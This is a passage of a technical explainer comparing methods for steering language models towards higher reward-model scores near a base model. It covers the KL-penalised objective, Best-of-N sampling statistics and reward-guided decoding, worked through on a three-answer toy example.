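# Generation-time and training-time methods for aligning language models: fine-tuning, value estimators and costs compared

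## The task, the terms and the five methods

A language model is a program that continues text. After its initial training, it can give many different answers to the same question, some more accurate, more helpful or less harmful than others. A common way to shift it towards the better answers uses a second program, a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and rates the answer's quality with a single number. The task is to get higher-scoring answers while keeping the language model close to the original, because a model that changes a lot tends to lose fluency, variety and other abilities that the score doesn't measure.

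Five methods for this task are in common use. Best-of-N sampling and reward-guided decoding leave the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and use extra computation on every answer. Iterative tuning, PPO and Monte-Carlo policy gradients change the weights, so the extra computation happens mostly during training and later answers need no more than before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys all five, and its comparison is the starting point here. All five have roughly the same mathematical target, which is easy to write down but very hard to reach, and most of the differences between the methods come from how each handles that difficulty.

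### Tokens, policies and a small example

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

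In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model is a policy whose action can be either the next token or the complete answer. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the complete answer, which takes one multiplication per token. Computing next-token probabilities from the probabilities of complete answers is harder, as explained below.

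The base model is the language model before any of the five methods is applied. It has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, though some authors use "base model" only for the model before that stage. From here on, "fine-tuning" means changing the weights of the model that answers, so training a separate reward model does not count.

A toy case makes the definitions concrete. Suppose one prompt has only three possible answers:

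| Answer | First token | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | u | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | v | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | u | 0.1 | 2 |

The base model's expected reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The best answer is also the rarest, and it shares its opening with the worst. A long calculation can be similar, since a correct solution and a wrong one can match for a page before they differ.

### The reward model

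Where do the rewards come from? Usually from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), training minimises the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

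loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt and r the score. The network itself is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one added layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it. If the toy rewards came from such a model, they would imply that people pick C over B about 73% of the time and C over A about 88% of the time.

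Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would work as well as 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the rewards does change the best policy. Doubling them all has the same effect on it as halving the penalty that holds it near the base model, so a penalty setting copied from another project is of little use unless the two projects' reward scales match.

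The scores are also noisy because annotators often disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early projects that trained models this way. For mathematics and code, a program that checks correctness can replace the reward model. It typically gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is far more reliable but much less informative about near misses.

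### The objective and its optimum

"Close to the base model" needs a measure, and the usual one is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence:

KL(policy ‖ base) = Σ policy(y) × log( policy(y) / base(y) )

with the sum running over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the policy puts weight on answers that the base model hardly ever gives. A policy that always answered C would stand log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats from the toy base model. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(base ‖ policy) is in general a different number.

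The objective that most of this work shares is

expected reward − beta × KL(policy ‖ base)

where beta sets the price of moving away. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the base model. The letter is a trap for anyone who reads the papers side by side: some write lambda for the same quantity, and Sun and van der Schaar use beta for its inverse in their formula.

There are two separate reasons for the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the more familiar one, which is that a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, so its scores become meaningless when the policy moves too far from them. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even with a flawless reward. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and the language model collapses to one answer per prompt. They argue that a full spread of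 answers is useful even in translation or in a sum with one right result, where a single best answer might seem to be enough, because the spread carries information about how uncertain the model is and because the most likely output is often poor.

Practice is similarly divided. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, a KL penalty was still the most popular restraint in 2026, present in most systems that train on human preferences. But Lambert also notes that many training runs for reasoning, where a program checks the answer, omit the penalty entirely. Omitting it is reasonable under the first argument, because a good checker stays accurate on unfamiliar answers, but the checker doesn't address the second argument.

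The best policy under the objective has an exact form, and the derivation is short. Write the KL term out and pull beta to the front:

objective = −beta × Σ policy(y) × log( policy(y) / [ base(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) ] )

The quantity in square brackets would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Call their actual sum Z, and divide by it:

tilted(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

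Substituting this back gives

objective = beta × log Z − beta × KL(policy ‖ tilted)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals the tilted policy. So the tilted policy is the unique optimum, and the objective is lower for any other policy by exactly beta times that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy.

For the toy prompt with beta = 1, the three products are 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739. They sum to Z = 2.154, and division gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Other values of beta give other compromises:

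| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilted, beta = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Tilted, beta = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, beta = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At beta = 1, the policy that always answers C gets the highest reward, but its objective is 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is lower than the base model's 0.50. The tilted policy's objective is 0.77.

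*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same family of policies also gives the highest expected reward available within a fixed KL budget. Sweeping beta from large to small traces out the whole frontier. No method, then, can get an expected reward above about 1.06 on the toy prompt while staying within 0.30 nats of the base model. The paper also proves that the gain in expected reward at the optimum equals beta times the sum of the two KL divergences, one in each direction. Here that is 0.297 + 0.268, or about 0.56, which matches the increase from 0.50 to 1.06 and so confirms the arithmetic.

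### Why the tilted policy is out of direct reach

With three answers, Z is a sum of three terms, but a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible answers that are 100 tokens long, which is too many to sum.

The product of base probability and exp(r/beta) is easy to compute for any finished answer, so not knowing Z would matter less if we only had to score finished answers. But generation goes token by token. To know how often the tilted policy should open with u, we have to add the weights of all the answers that begin with u, which in the toy case are A and C. In a real case, these answers form a tree that branches at every token. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that no shortcut exists in general and that rescaling only the current token's probabilities gives a different policy, because different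 next tokens lead to different sets of endings.

One exact procedure needs neither Z nor the tree. It draws a complete answer from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to exp(r/beta), and otherwise discards it and draws again. This takes 3.4 draws on average for the toy prompt at beta = 1, but it can be impractically slow for long answers. The running time grows with the largest ratio between an answer's tilted and base probabilities. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this ratio can reach 2^n for an answer of n tokens, or about 10^30 at 100 tokens, even when no single token becomes more than twice as likely.

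So every practical method approximates the target distribution. Korbak and colleagues divide these methods into two families that statisticians will recognise. One adjusts a model's weights until its distribution is close to the target. The other leaves the model unchanged and builds samples that look as if they came from the target. A bad result can therefore have two causes. Either the target was wrong because the reward model did not capture what people wanted, or the method did not get close enough to the target. The two problems need entirely different remedies, but readers can't tell which one occurred from a comparison that reports only a final score.

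### The value function

The reward arrives only once, after the last token, which makes both training and decoding harder without an estimate of how a partly written answer will turn out. The value function gives this estimate as the expected reward if the model goes on writing. For the toy base model, the value is 0.5 before it has written anything. After u, the model ends in A six times out of seven and in C once, so the value is 2/7, or 0.29. After v, the value is 1.

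If the model writes C during training, it receives a reward of 2. A rule that uses only the final reward gives both tokens equal credit. The value function distinguishes them by tracking the expected reward, which u lowered by 0.21, from 0.5 to 0.29, and the ending raised by 1.71, to 2. Researchers call these changes advantages, and training raises the probability of tokens whose advantage is positive. The rule that uses only the final reward is correct on average but noisy, and the noise becomes serious when a single number has to account for thousands of tokens.

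Nobody can compute the value function exactly for a real model. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, that would require generating every possible continuation, scoring each, and weighting each score by its probability. A common substitute is a value estimator, or critic, a second network that learns to predict the value from the text so far. The value depends on the policy generating the text, so what the critic must predict changes when the policy does. Under the toy base model, v is the better opening, with a value of 1 against 0.29 for u. Under the tilted policy with beta = 1, C follows u 55% of the time and u has a value of 1.10, which makes u the better opening.

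Methods that steer the model during decoding face the same gap, because they must score unfinished text and a reward model trained only on finished answers is not guaranteed to do that well. In principle, they can use a close relative of the value function, which averages exp(r/beta) over the base model's continuations instead of averaging the reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that multiplying each next-token probability by this average, then rescaling, reproduces the tilted policy exactly. In the example, the averages are 1.91 after u and 2.72 after v. Multiplying them by the base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and rescaling gives 0.62 and 0.38, the tilted policy's probabilities of beginning with u and v. This average is normally as intractable as Z, so practitioners train a network to estimate it from sampled answers or use a rougher score.

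### Five ways to approximate it

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N complete answers from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't need to score unfinished text, and all its computation happens at generation time.

*Reward-guided decoding* shifts next-token probabilities towards high-scoring continuations as the model generates an answer. How well it works depends on how accurate the scores for unfinished answers are.

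*Iterative tuning* samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the model to imitate them. It then repeats this with the updated model, usually for a few rounds.

*PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers that of tokens that turned out worse, while limiting how much any one update can change the policy. A critic, trained alongside the policy, estimates the expected outcome.

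*Monte-Carlo policy gradients*, which include REINFORCE, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), use reinforcement learning without a critic. They compare each finished answer's reward with a simple average of rewards, which RLOO and GRPO take over several answers to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is not among the five methods because it trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

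PPO with a critic was long the default training method, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent work favours methods without a critic, especially GRPO. Sun and van der Schaar compare the five methods as follows.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Value estimator | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | No | Easy to build; better answers with no training | Heavy computation for each answer |
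| Iterative tuning | Yes | No | Stable and effective without reinforcement learning | Rounds must follow one another, which limits parallel running |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Long track record and wide use | Complicated to train; sensitive to its settings |
| Monte-Carlo | Yes | No | Simple idea, no value network, strong results in practice | None listed |
| Reward-guided decoding | No | No | Control during writing, with no fine-tuning | Search can be costly; depends heavily on a reward model that is accurate in fine detail |

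These are a survey's judgements, drawn from separate papers, and they are tested in the following sections. Some entries already look doubtful. The cell for Monte-Carlo methods is empty, but dropping the critic means losing the token-by-token credit assignment that the value function offers. Reward-guided decoding has a "no" under value estimator, which is correct in that the method can run on a reward model alone. But something still has to score unfinished answers, and whatever does so acts as a value function.

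## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest of the five methods. It has three steps:

1. Draw N complete answers to the prompt from the base model, each independently of the others.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

The procedure requires no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, so it works on a model that someone else runs and that returns only text. It also needs no value estimator, because it compares samples only once they are complete. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that when people's preferences change, the developer can replace the reward model without changing the language model.

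A sample can be more than a piece of text. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) treats an AI agent's whole run as one sample and scores it by its best verified submission. In another version, one sample is a team of agents that share a forum. The mathematics below also applies to these cases if the runs or teams are independent.

Leading laboratories use parallel sampling with selection in their products. Google's Deep Think mode lets Gemini "generate many ideas at once and consider them simultaneously" before it answers, according to a Google description quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announces an upgraded version for paying subscribers. Deep Think can also revise and combine ideas, which Best-of-N never does. An experiment in Anthropic's 2025 post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is closer to Best-of-N. Anthropic's researchers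 sampled several independent lines of reasoning and chose one by majority vote, by asking a second model to check the work, or with a learned scoring function, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*.

### The distribution of the returned answer

Drawing N answers and keeping the best amounts to sampling from a new policy, and that policy has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than answer y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Because the draws are independent, all N of them score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all N score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. The top score equals y's score when the first of these happens without the second. If no two different answers have the same reward, then

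best-of-N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this form. On the toy prompt with N = 4, the method returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. It returns B with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.53, and C with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. The expected reward rises from 0.50 to 1.21, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.52 nats.

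This distribution differs from the tilted policy's. The tilted policy 0.52 nats from the base model has a beta of about 0.76, gives the three answers probabilities of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.45, and gets an expected reward of 1.26. The two differ because Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 200 instead of 2, Best-of-4 would return C exactly as often as before, while a tilted policy with the same beta would return C almost every time. In practice the loss seems to be small, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues find Best-of-N close to the theoretical limit on two real tasks.

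Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) count this insensitivity to scale as an advantage in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, where they also train a model to imitate the procedure. Any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the result unchanged, so there is no need to match beta to the reward scale. Instead, N plays the role of 1/beta. At N = 1 the policy is the base model, and as N grows without limit the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. However, optimizing more strongly for the reward always requires generating more text.

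### KL divergence and win rate

When the possible answers are so numerous that no two draws ever tie, two short formulas describe the method completely. Replace each answer by its rank u, the fraction of the base model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks lies below u with probability u^N, so its density is N × u^(N−1), against a density of 1 for the base model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

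KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because the average of log u for the highest of N ranks is −1/N.

The win rate of Best-of-N is the probability that the answer it returns scores higher than one fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. The comparison involves N + 1 draws, N for Best-of-N and one for the base model. Each is equally likely to score highest, so Best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1).

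Neither formula depends on the language model or the reward model, which makes them convenient but limits what the win rate can show. The same reward model both selects the answers and scores the comparison. A scorer that assigned random numbers and reused them for the comparison would also produce a win rate of 80% at N = 4, so a separate judge is needed to show whether the answers got better.

| N | KL without ties (nats) | Win rate without ties | KL on the toy prompt | Win rate on the toy prompt |
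|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.52 | 76% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.62 | 91.3% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.29 | 95.0% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 2.30 | 95.0% |

Increasing the number of samples from one to four raises the win rate by 30 percentage points. Going from 64 to 1,024 raises it by 1.4 points, but requires 960 more answers per prompt and increases the KL divergence by 2.8 nats.

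On the toy prompt, both figures stop rising much earlier. Researchers had long treated log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. The formula measures how far the method shifts a continuous ranking, whereas each real answer covers a range of ranks. Answer A covers every rank from 0 to 0.6, so shifts within that range don't change the output. Merging ranks in this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate for a similar reason, because a repeated answer can only tie with itself.

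Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The KL divergence is also bounded whenever a program marks answers as right or wrong and the software picks at random among the right ones. If the base model is right with probability p, the bound is log(1/p).

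Beirami and colleagues bound the formula's error by 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the base model's most likely answer. For long, open-ended answers that probability is tiny, so the formula is accurate at ordinary values of N. It is less accurate for prompts with one obvious answer. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. Published charts that plot reward or win rate against the formula can therefore make Best-of-N look worse than it is, but never better.

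For anyone who needs the true figure, the paper proposes an estimate based on ε, the base model's probability of the returned answer:

estimate = (1 − ε)^N × [ log N + (N − 1) × log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N ] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) × log( (1 − (1 − ε)^N) / ε )

When ε is tiny, the estimate reduces to the old formula, and when N is very large, it reduces to log(1/ε). On the toy prompt with N = 4, it averages 0.59, between the true value of 0.52 and the bound of 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true value, and tens of thousands of random trials support this. Unlike Best-of-N itself, the estimate requires access to the model's probabilities.

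### Choosing N, the temperature and the scorer

The best way to choose N is to plot the average best score against N on a sample of real prompts. One set of, say, 64 answers per prompt is enough for every N up to 64, because the best score can be averaged over all subsets of each smaller size. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* gives an example with five runs, where the expected best score is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

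Such curves usually flatten fast. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) measured Best-of-N on code-generation tasks that can be checked by running the code. The success rate was 53.3% with one sample, 72.4% with two, 89.5% with four, 98.2% with eight and 99.9% with sixteen. If every task had the same 53.3% chance of success, the rate would have been 78% with two samples and 95% with four. The measured rates are lower because the tasks differ in difficulty, and a second sample adds little on the easy ones. The figures come from one subset of tasks and two random seeds, and the confidence interval at four samples is 60% to 100%, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact values.

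A fixed N wastes computation because prompts differ, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) studies how to set N for each prompt. The simplest adaptive rule, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws answers one at a time until one reaches a set score. On the toy prompt with a threshold of 1, this takes 2.5 draws on average and gives an expected reward of 1.25, slightly better than Best-of-4 with fewer draws. But its KL divergence from the base model is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.52 for Best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues find that, in general, rewind-and-repeat gets more reward for a given amount of computation, while Best-of-N gets a better win rate for a given KL divergence. With a reliable checker, I expect most users to care more about computation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a learned reward model, accuracy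 can rise at first and then fall as N grows, which is another reason to keep N modest.

Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the N answers are almost identical, and choosing among them gains nothing. At high temperatures the answers vary more but their average quality falls, and eventually this loss outweighs the gain from choosing. The best temperature depends on N, so the two are worth tuning together. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) tried seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.5 and counted how many problems the model solved at least once in four samples. This is a sensible test because variety raises the count only when it produces solutions. The best temperature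 also varies between problems. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that spreading the samples evenly over a range of temperatures can beat any single value, though using a single value remains the norm. Changing the temperature also changes the policy that generates the answers, so the KL formula then measures the distance from that altered policy rather than from the base model.

The choice of scorer probably matters most. Ichihara and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write 128 answers to each prompt, at temperature 1.0 and with the least likely tokens cut off. Five reward models each picked a winner, and a sixth judged the results. If scorer and judge had agreed perfectly, the picks would have beaten a random answer about 99% of the time. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the best scorer's picks (RM-Mistral-7B) won 97% of the time and the weakest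 scorer's (SHP-Large) won 70%. On prompts that test harmlessness, SHP-Large's picks won only 47% of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random. Because the judge is also a reward model, a scorer that shares its errors would look better than it is.

Best-of-N sampling can choose an answer without a reward model that scores each one individually. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one method that compares pairs of answers in a knockout tournament and another, self-certainty, that uses only the model's output probabilities. The survey also covers speculative rejection, which saves computation by stopping weak answers early.

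Ties also need a rule. They are rare with a learned reward model but constant with a pass/fail checker, where several answers may all score 1. Picking at random is neutral, while taking whichever answer finishes first favours short ones. A second criterion can do better, such as a reward model applied only to the answers that passed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* uses surprisal, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model, as the second criterion and reports that this matched an oracle that always picks the best correct program.

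### Soft and regularised selection

Plain Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring answer, so N is its only control. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second control by changing the last step. After drawing and scoring N answers, the software picks one at random, choosing answer i with probability

exp(rᵢ/beta) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/beta)

where the sum runs over the N answers. As beta approaches 0 this becomes plain Best-of-N. When beta is very large, all N answers are equally likely and the result is the base model again. In between, the policy approaches the tilted policy with the same beta as N grows.

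On the toy prompt with beta = 1 and N = 4, soft Best-of-N returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, against 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 for the tilted policy. It returns C too rarely because only 34% of batches contain a C. The paper proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the soft one is at most log(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of exp(r/beta) under the base model divided by its squared mean. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is guaranteed to be at most g nats when beta is at least 1/log(1 + 4Ng). With 64 samples and a gap of 0.1 nats, that means a beta of about 0.31 or more. Smaller values of beta give the reward more weight and need more samples to stay accurate. Because the rule uses the size of the rewards, the choice of beta again depends on their scale.

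Regularised selection keeps the single best pick but subtracts a penalty from the reward first. Ichihara and colleagues compare three penalties, each multiplied by a strength that they also call beta and tune on separate prompts:

- The base-probability penalty is −log base(y), which counts against answers that the base model was unlikely to write.
- The distance penalty is the answer's average distance in meaning from the other samples, which counts against outliers.
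- The length penalty is 1 divided by the number of tokens, which counts against very short answers.

The table gives win rates against plain Best-of-N in four of the fifteen combinations of prompts and scorer tested, so 50% means no difference. The rank correlation shows how well the scorer agreed with the judge. The "most typical answer" column gives results for a method that ignores the reward and picks the answer closest in meaning to the rest.

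| Prompts and scorer | Rank correlation | Most typical answer | Base-probability penalty | Distance penalty | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 6.1% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 36.0% | 47.7% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 50.7% | 40.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 57.4% | 46.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% |

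With a good scorer, the penalties change almost nothing. The distance penalty helps most where the scorer is nearly useless, and in those cases picking the typical answer without using any reward also beats plain Best-of-N. Most of that gain therefore probably comes from relying less on the scorer, and a better scorer would be the more direct remedy. The length penalty is the safest of the three, with win rates between 49.9% and 54.8% across all fifteen combinations. The base-probability penalty never helped, even though tuning always chose the smallest available strength. A different penalty on unlikely answers, based on the chi-squared divergence, does reduce the harm from a faulty scorer, according to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026).

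Ichihara and colleagues also test a randomised rule that resembles soft Best-of-N but multiplies each answer's weight by its base probability. The samples already come from the base model, so this counts the base probability twice. The rule did worse than plain Best-of-N in all fifteen combinations and worse than a random pick in ten of them. These results are a reason to avoid the extra factor, but they don't show how well soft Best-of-N would have done.

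### Recognising failure

Near-identical samples are the easiest failure to detect. The signs are few distinct answers and a top score barely above the average. For mathematics, the count should be of distinct final results, since twenty differently worded solutions may share one mistake. If the repeated answer is right, the extra samples only waste computation, and a smaller N would do. If it is wrong, a higher temperature or a reworded prompt may help, but more samples from the same settings probably won't.

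When the top score stops rising, the method may have found the best answer the model can give, or the next better one may be too rare to appear. An answer with probability p turns up at least once in N draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3/p draws. Beirami and colleagues construct a case with 200 possible answers, in which the best three have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The KL divergence levels off, then climbs again at around 1,000 samples and once more at around 100,000. A plot that ends at 64 samples would show only the first plateau. Whichever explanation is right, the response for most users is to stop adding samples and change the model or the prompt.

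The third failure is that the N samples include a good answer but the scorer doesn't pick it. Detecting this takes a set of prompts with known solutions and three measurements: the success rate of a single sample, the success rate of the picked answer, and the share of prompts for which at least one of the N samples is right. That share is the highest success rate any scorer could reach. If it is high and the picked answers fall well short of it, the problem is the scorer, but no scorer can make up for a low share.

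OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives two of these figures for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, so perfect selection among four attempts would add 11 percentage points. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance of success had been 55.9% on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Its failures were instead concentrated in tasks that it hardly ever solves, where a better scorer would make little difference.

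## Reward-guided decoding

Best-of-N sampling can only return an answer that the base model writes in full. If a good answer takes 20 correct choices in a row, and the model gets each one right half the time, it produces that answer about once in a million samples. Reward-guided decoding scores the text at every choice, while the model is still writing, and makes higher-scoring continuations more likely. With perfect scores for unfinished text, the model would reach the same answer in 20 guided choices. Real scores are far from perfect, and most research on this method is about where to get better ones.

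### Guiding each token

Call the text written so far the prefix. To add one token, the software does the following:

1. Take the k tokens that the base model considers most likely to come next.
2. Append each of them to the prefix and score the k extended prefixes.
3. Add score/beta to each token's log-probability.
4. Turn the results back into probabilities that sum to one, and draw the next token from them.

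The loop ends when it draws the end-of-sequence token. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies by beta instead of dividing by it, so its setting of 1.5 for summaries is a beta of 0.67 here.

Keeping only the top k tokens limits the number of scores and excludes tokens that make no sense, but with k = 10, a useful token ranked eleventh can never appear. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) keep the other tokens available and give them the average score of the k candidates. Some versions choose the top candidate in step 4 instead of drawing at random, so a given prompt always gets the same answer.

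This procedure needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights. Han and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5, whose interface returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer on GPT-3.5's responses to about 8,000 queries for a home-search tool. Guidance raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9%, and from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included a worked example.

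### Guiding each block

The other version draws M short continuations, such as single sentences, from the base model, scores the text with each one appended, keeps one and repeats. It can keep the highest-scoring continuation or pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/beta). Zhu and Lu (2026) analyse the random rule in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. They point out that the probability of a whole sentence is usually impractical to compute, so a sentence-level method has to work from samples alone. This version does not need token probabilities, but the caller must be able to stop the model after each continuation and resume it from a chosen text.

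If a block is long enough to hold the whole answer, the random rule is soft Best-of-N sampling. If a block is a single token and M is large, the result is close to that of the token-level procedure. Longer blocks provide more complete text to score but leave fewer points at which to steer generation.

### The score that makes guidance exact

Sun and van der Schaar's comparison lists reward-guided decoding as needing no value estimator. That is untrue of exact guidance, which follows the rule of Rohatgi and colleagues: multiply each token's probability by the average of exp(reward/beta) over all the ways the base model might finish the extended prefix, then rescale. With E[exp(reward/beta) | prefix] standing for that average, the rule is

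tilted(token | prefix) = base(token | prefix) × E[exp(reward/beta) | extended prefix] / E[exp(reward/beta) | prefix]

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. Taking logarithms shows that step 3 is exact if the score is

soft value = beta × log E[exp(reward/beta) | extended prefix]

The soft value of a finished answer is its reward. For an unfinished answer, it lies between the expected reward and the best reward still reachable. It approaches the expected reward as beta grows and the best reachable reward as beta shrinks.

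On the toy prompt with beta = 1, the soft value is 0.65 after u and 1 after v. The table compares this value with three other scores for the first token. In every row, the true reward guides the choice of the second token.

| Score for the first token | After u | After v | Probability of u | Expected reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| Plain expected reward | 0.29 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
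| Soft value | 0.65 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Best reachable reward | 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.62 |

Only the soft value gives u its correct probability of 0.62. The plain expected reward is too low after u because it is calculated as if the base model wrote the rest without guidance. C would then follow u one time in seven, but with continued guidance it follows 55% of the time. This error matters little at beta = 1 but grows with stronger guidance. At beta = 0.5, u should have probability 0.73, but using the plain expected reward gives it 0.36, and the guided model's expected reward drops from 1.59 to 1.29.

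The plain expected reward exactly solves the narrower problem in which guidance changes one token and the base model writes everything after it. Han and colleagues present it as the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, but the toy prompt is a counterexample. The plain version does have practical advantages. The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values, so Han and colleagues could train separate scorers for three qualities of a summary and mix them during decoding. A user can also change beta without retraining the scorer, whereas a network trained to predict the soft value is tied to one beta and one combination of rewards.

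Exact guidance therefore needs the soft value, but the four steps will run with whatever score is to hand.

### Reward models that have only seen finished answers

The easiest way to score a prefix is to apply an ordinary reward model to it as if it were a finished answer. Khanov and colleagues do this in ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, 2024). Rashid and colleagues prove that training such a model does not determine its scores for prefixes, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of complete answers. If an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, training determines the sum but not how it is divided among the tokens.

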